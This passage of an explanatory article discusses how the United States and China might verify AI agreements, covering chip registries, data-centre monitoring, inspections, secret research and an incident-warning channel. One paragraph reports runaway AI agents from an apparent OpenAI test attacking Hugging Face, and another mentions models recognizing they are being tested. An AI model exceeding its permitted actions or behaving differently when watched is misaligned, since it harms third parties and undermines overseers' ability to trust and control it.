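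Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the United States and China could in principle register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check a random sample to confirm that the chips are where their owners say. The registry would miss many chips sold before it began and those already smuggled into China. It would also depend on China reporting its own production. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy, while it tried to build its own supply. If so, American sales records will reveal less about China's computing power over time, and export controls may be making this form of verification harder.

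**Monitoring data centres.** Each country could check the other's declarations against satellite images, which show large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment but not what the chips are doing. A country could also spread 30,000 chips over ten sites, each drawing about 4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Google trained a version of its Gemini model across several sites in 2023, so training across sites is practical.

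Sensors inside a data centre could reveal more. In the older way of training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while serving customers requires much less traffic between distant chips. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding its successes. These attempts produce traffic much like that of ordinary use, so traffic alone is becoming a less reliable sign of training.

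**Inspections.** In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to see whether the records matched the snapshots. This could show that the developer had reported a declared run accurately, but inspectors would still have to find the chips used for undeclared runs.

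Inspectors could also steal secrets. A model's weights are worth billions of dollars, and neither government would want the other's engineers near them. Inspectors could use sealed equipment that reported only agreed information, such as whether a training run had exceeded a limit, but both countries would have to trust the equipment, and nobody has yet built any that two hostile governments accept. A 1987 missile treaty is a partial precedent. Under it, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. But they were checking large metal objects at a gate, which is much easier than checking software.

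**Secret research** might escape all these methods. A small team can test a better training method on a modest number of chips, and the result may be a short piece of code. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could stay within the same computing limit and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it only delayed progress.

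A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would be unusually easy to verify because publication is impossible to hide. But once the weights are out, people in any country can remove the safeguards or train the model further, often with little computing power, and inspectors can't visit all of them. China would give up more under such a ban because its developers lead in models with downloadable weights and have used them to win customers abroad.

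### Agreements that need little checking

The sensible order is to begin with promises that are useful even if neither side can check them fully:

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Means available |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious incidents | Whether the other side stayed silent | Reports from victims and researchers |
| Shared test methods | Whether the methods work | Its own laboratories |
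| Human involvement in major military actions | Whether a person really decides | Almost none |
| A list of large data centres | Whether any are missing | Satellites and power records |
| A limit on computing power for training | What the chips are doing | Inspections and new monitoring equipment |
| A general slowdown | Computing power, secret research and use inside companies | No complete method |

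The incident channel could matter a great deal if China mistook runaway AI agents for an American government attack. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, its security staff would have seen an organized attack from rented American servers, and the Chinese government might have suspected American intelligence. Promptly telling Chinese officials that the attackers were a company's runaway agents, and how to block them, could prevent retaliation and limit the damage. But OpenAI took days to connect its test with the attack, and a government cannot warn anyone about an incident that its own companies have not noticed or reported. Domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly would make the channel more useful.

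A channel also works only if both sides are willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet government publicly admitted the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments will also be tempted to hide AI incidents to avoid embarrassment. The penalties for silence that Yuyuan Tantian raised might help, but only if the other side could discover the incident on its own.

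Shared test methods need less goodwill, because each country can try a method on its own models and drop it if it doesn't work. But some tests are risky to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make bioweapons shows which steps are hardest, and a collection of hacking tests is useful for training a hacker. Methods for checking whether an agent obeys limits, or whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, are safer to exchange.

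Abiri suggested that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring it close to what Harris asked for. Each country could write these requirements into its own law and publish enough about the results to show the other roughly what its companies had done. Neither would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Whether either country would keep its word

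Many Americans expect China to cheat. In 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Security firms saw such attacks decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Washington should therefore not rely heavily on Chinese promises it cannot check. This is a strong argument against a long slowdown with today's verification methods, but a much weaker one against an incident channel, because the United States would lose little if China failed to use it.

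Others worry that the United States would lose its lead by negotiating. Talks alone do not slow anyone down, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump met Xi. The real danger is that China could demand better chips in return for a promise to slow down, then use them to catch up if the deal collapsed. The United States could reduce this risk by keeping its controls until verification worked, or by offering benefits that it could easily withdraw. China may refuse such terms, but the modest agreements would still be available.

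Harris did not discuss whether the United States might break an agreement, but China has good reason to consider it. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The country in the lead also has the most to gain from continuing to race, and American AI is developed by private companies that a president's promise does not bind.

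A treaty would be harder to leave than an informal deal, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. A domestic law would reassure China more. If Congress required independent monitoring of American developers, as Harris wants, assessors would work inside the companies and Chinese officials could read the published findings. A future president who wanted to abandon the rules would have to either persuade Congress to repeal them or visibly stop enforcing them, and both would give China some warning.
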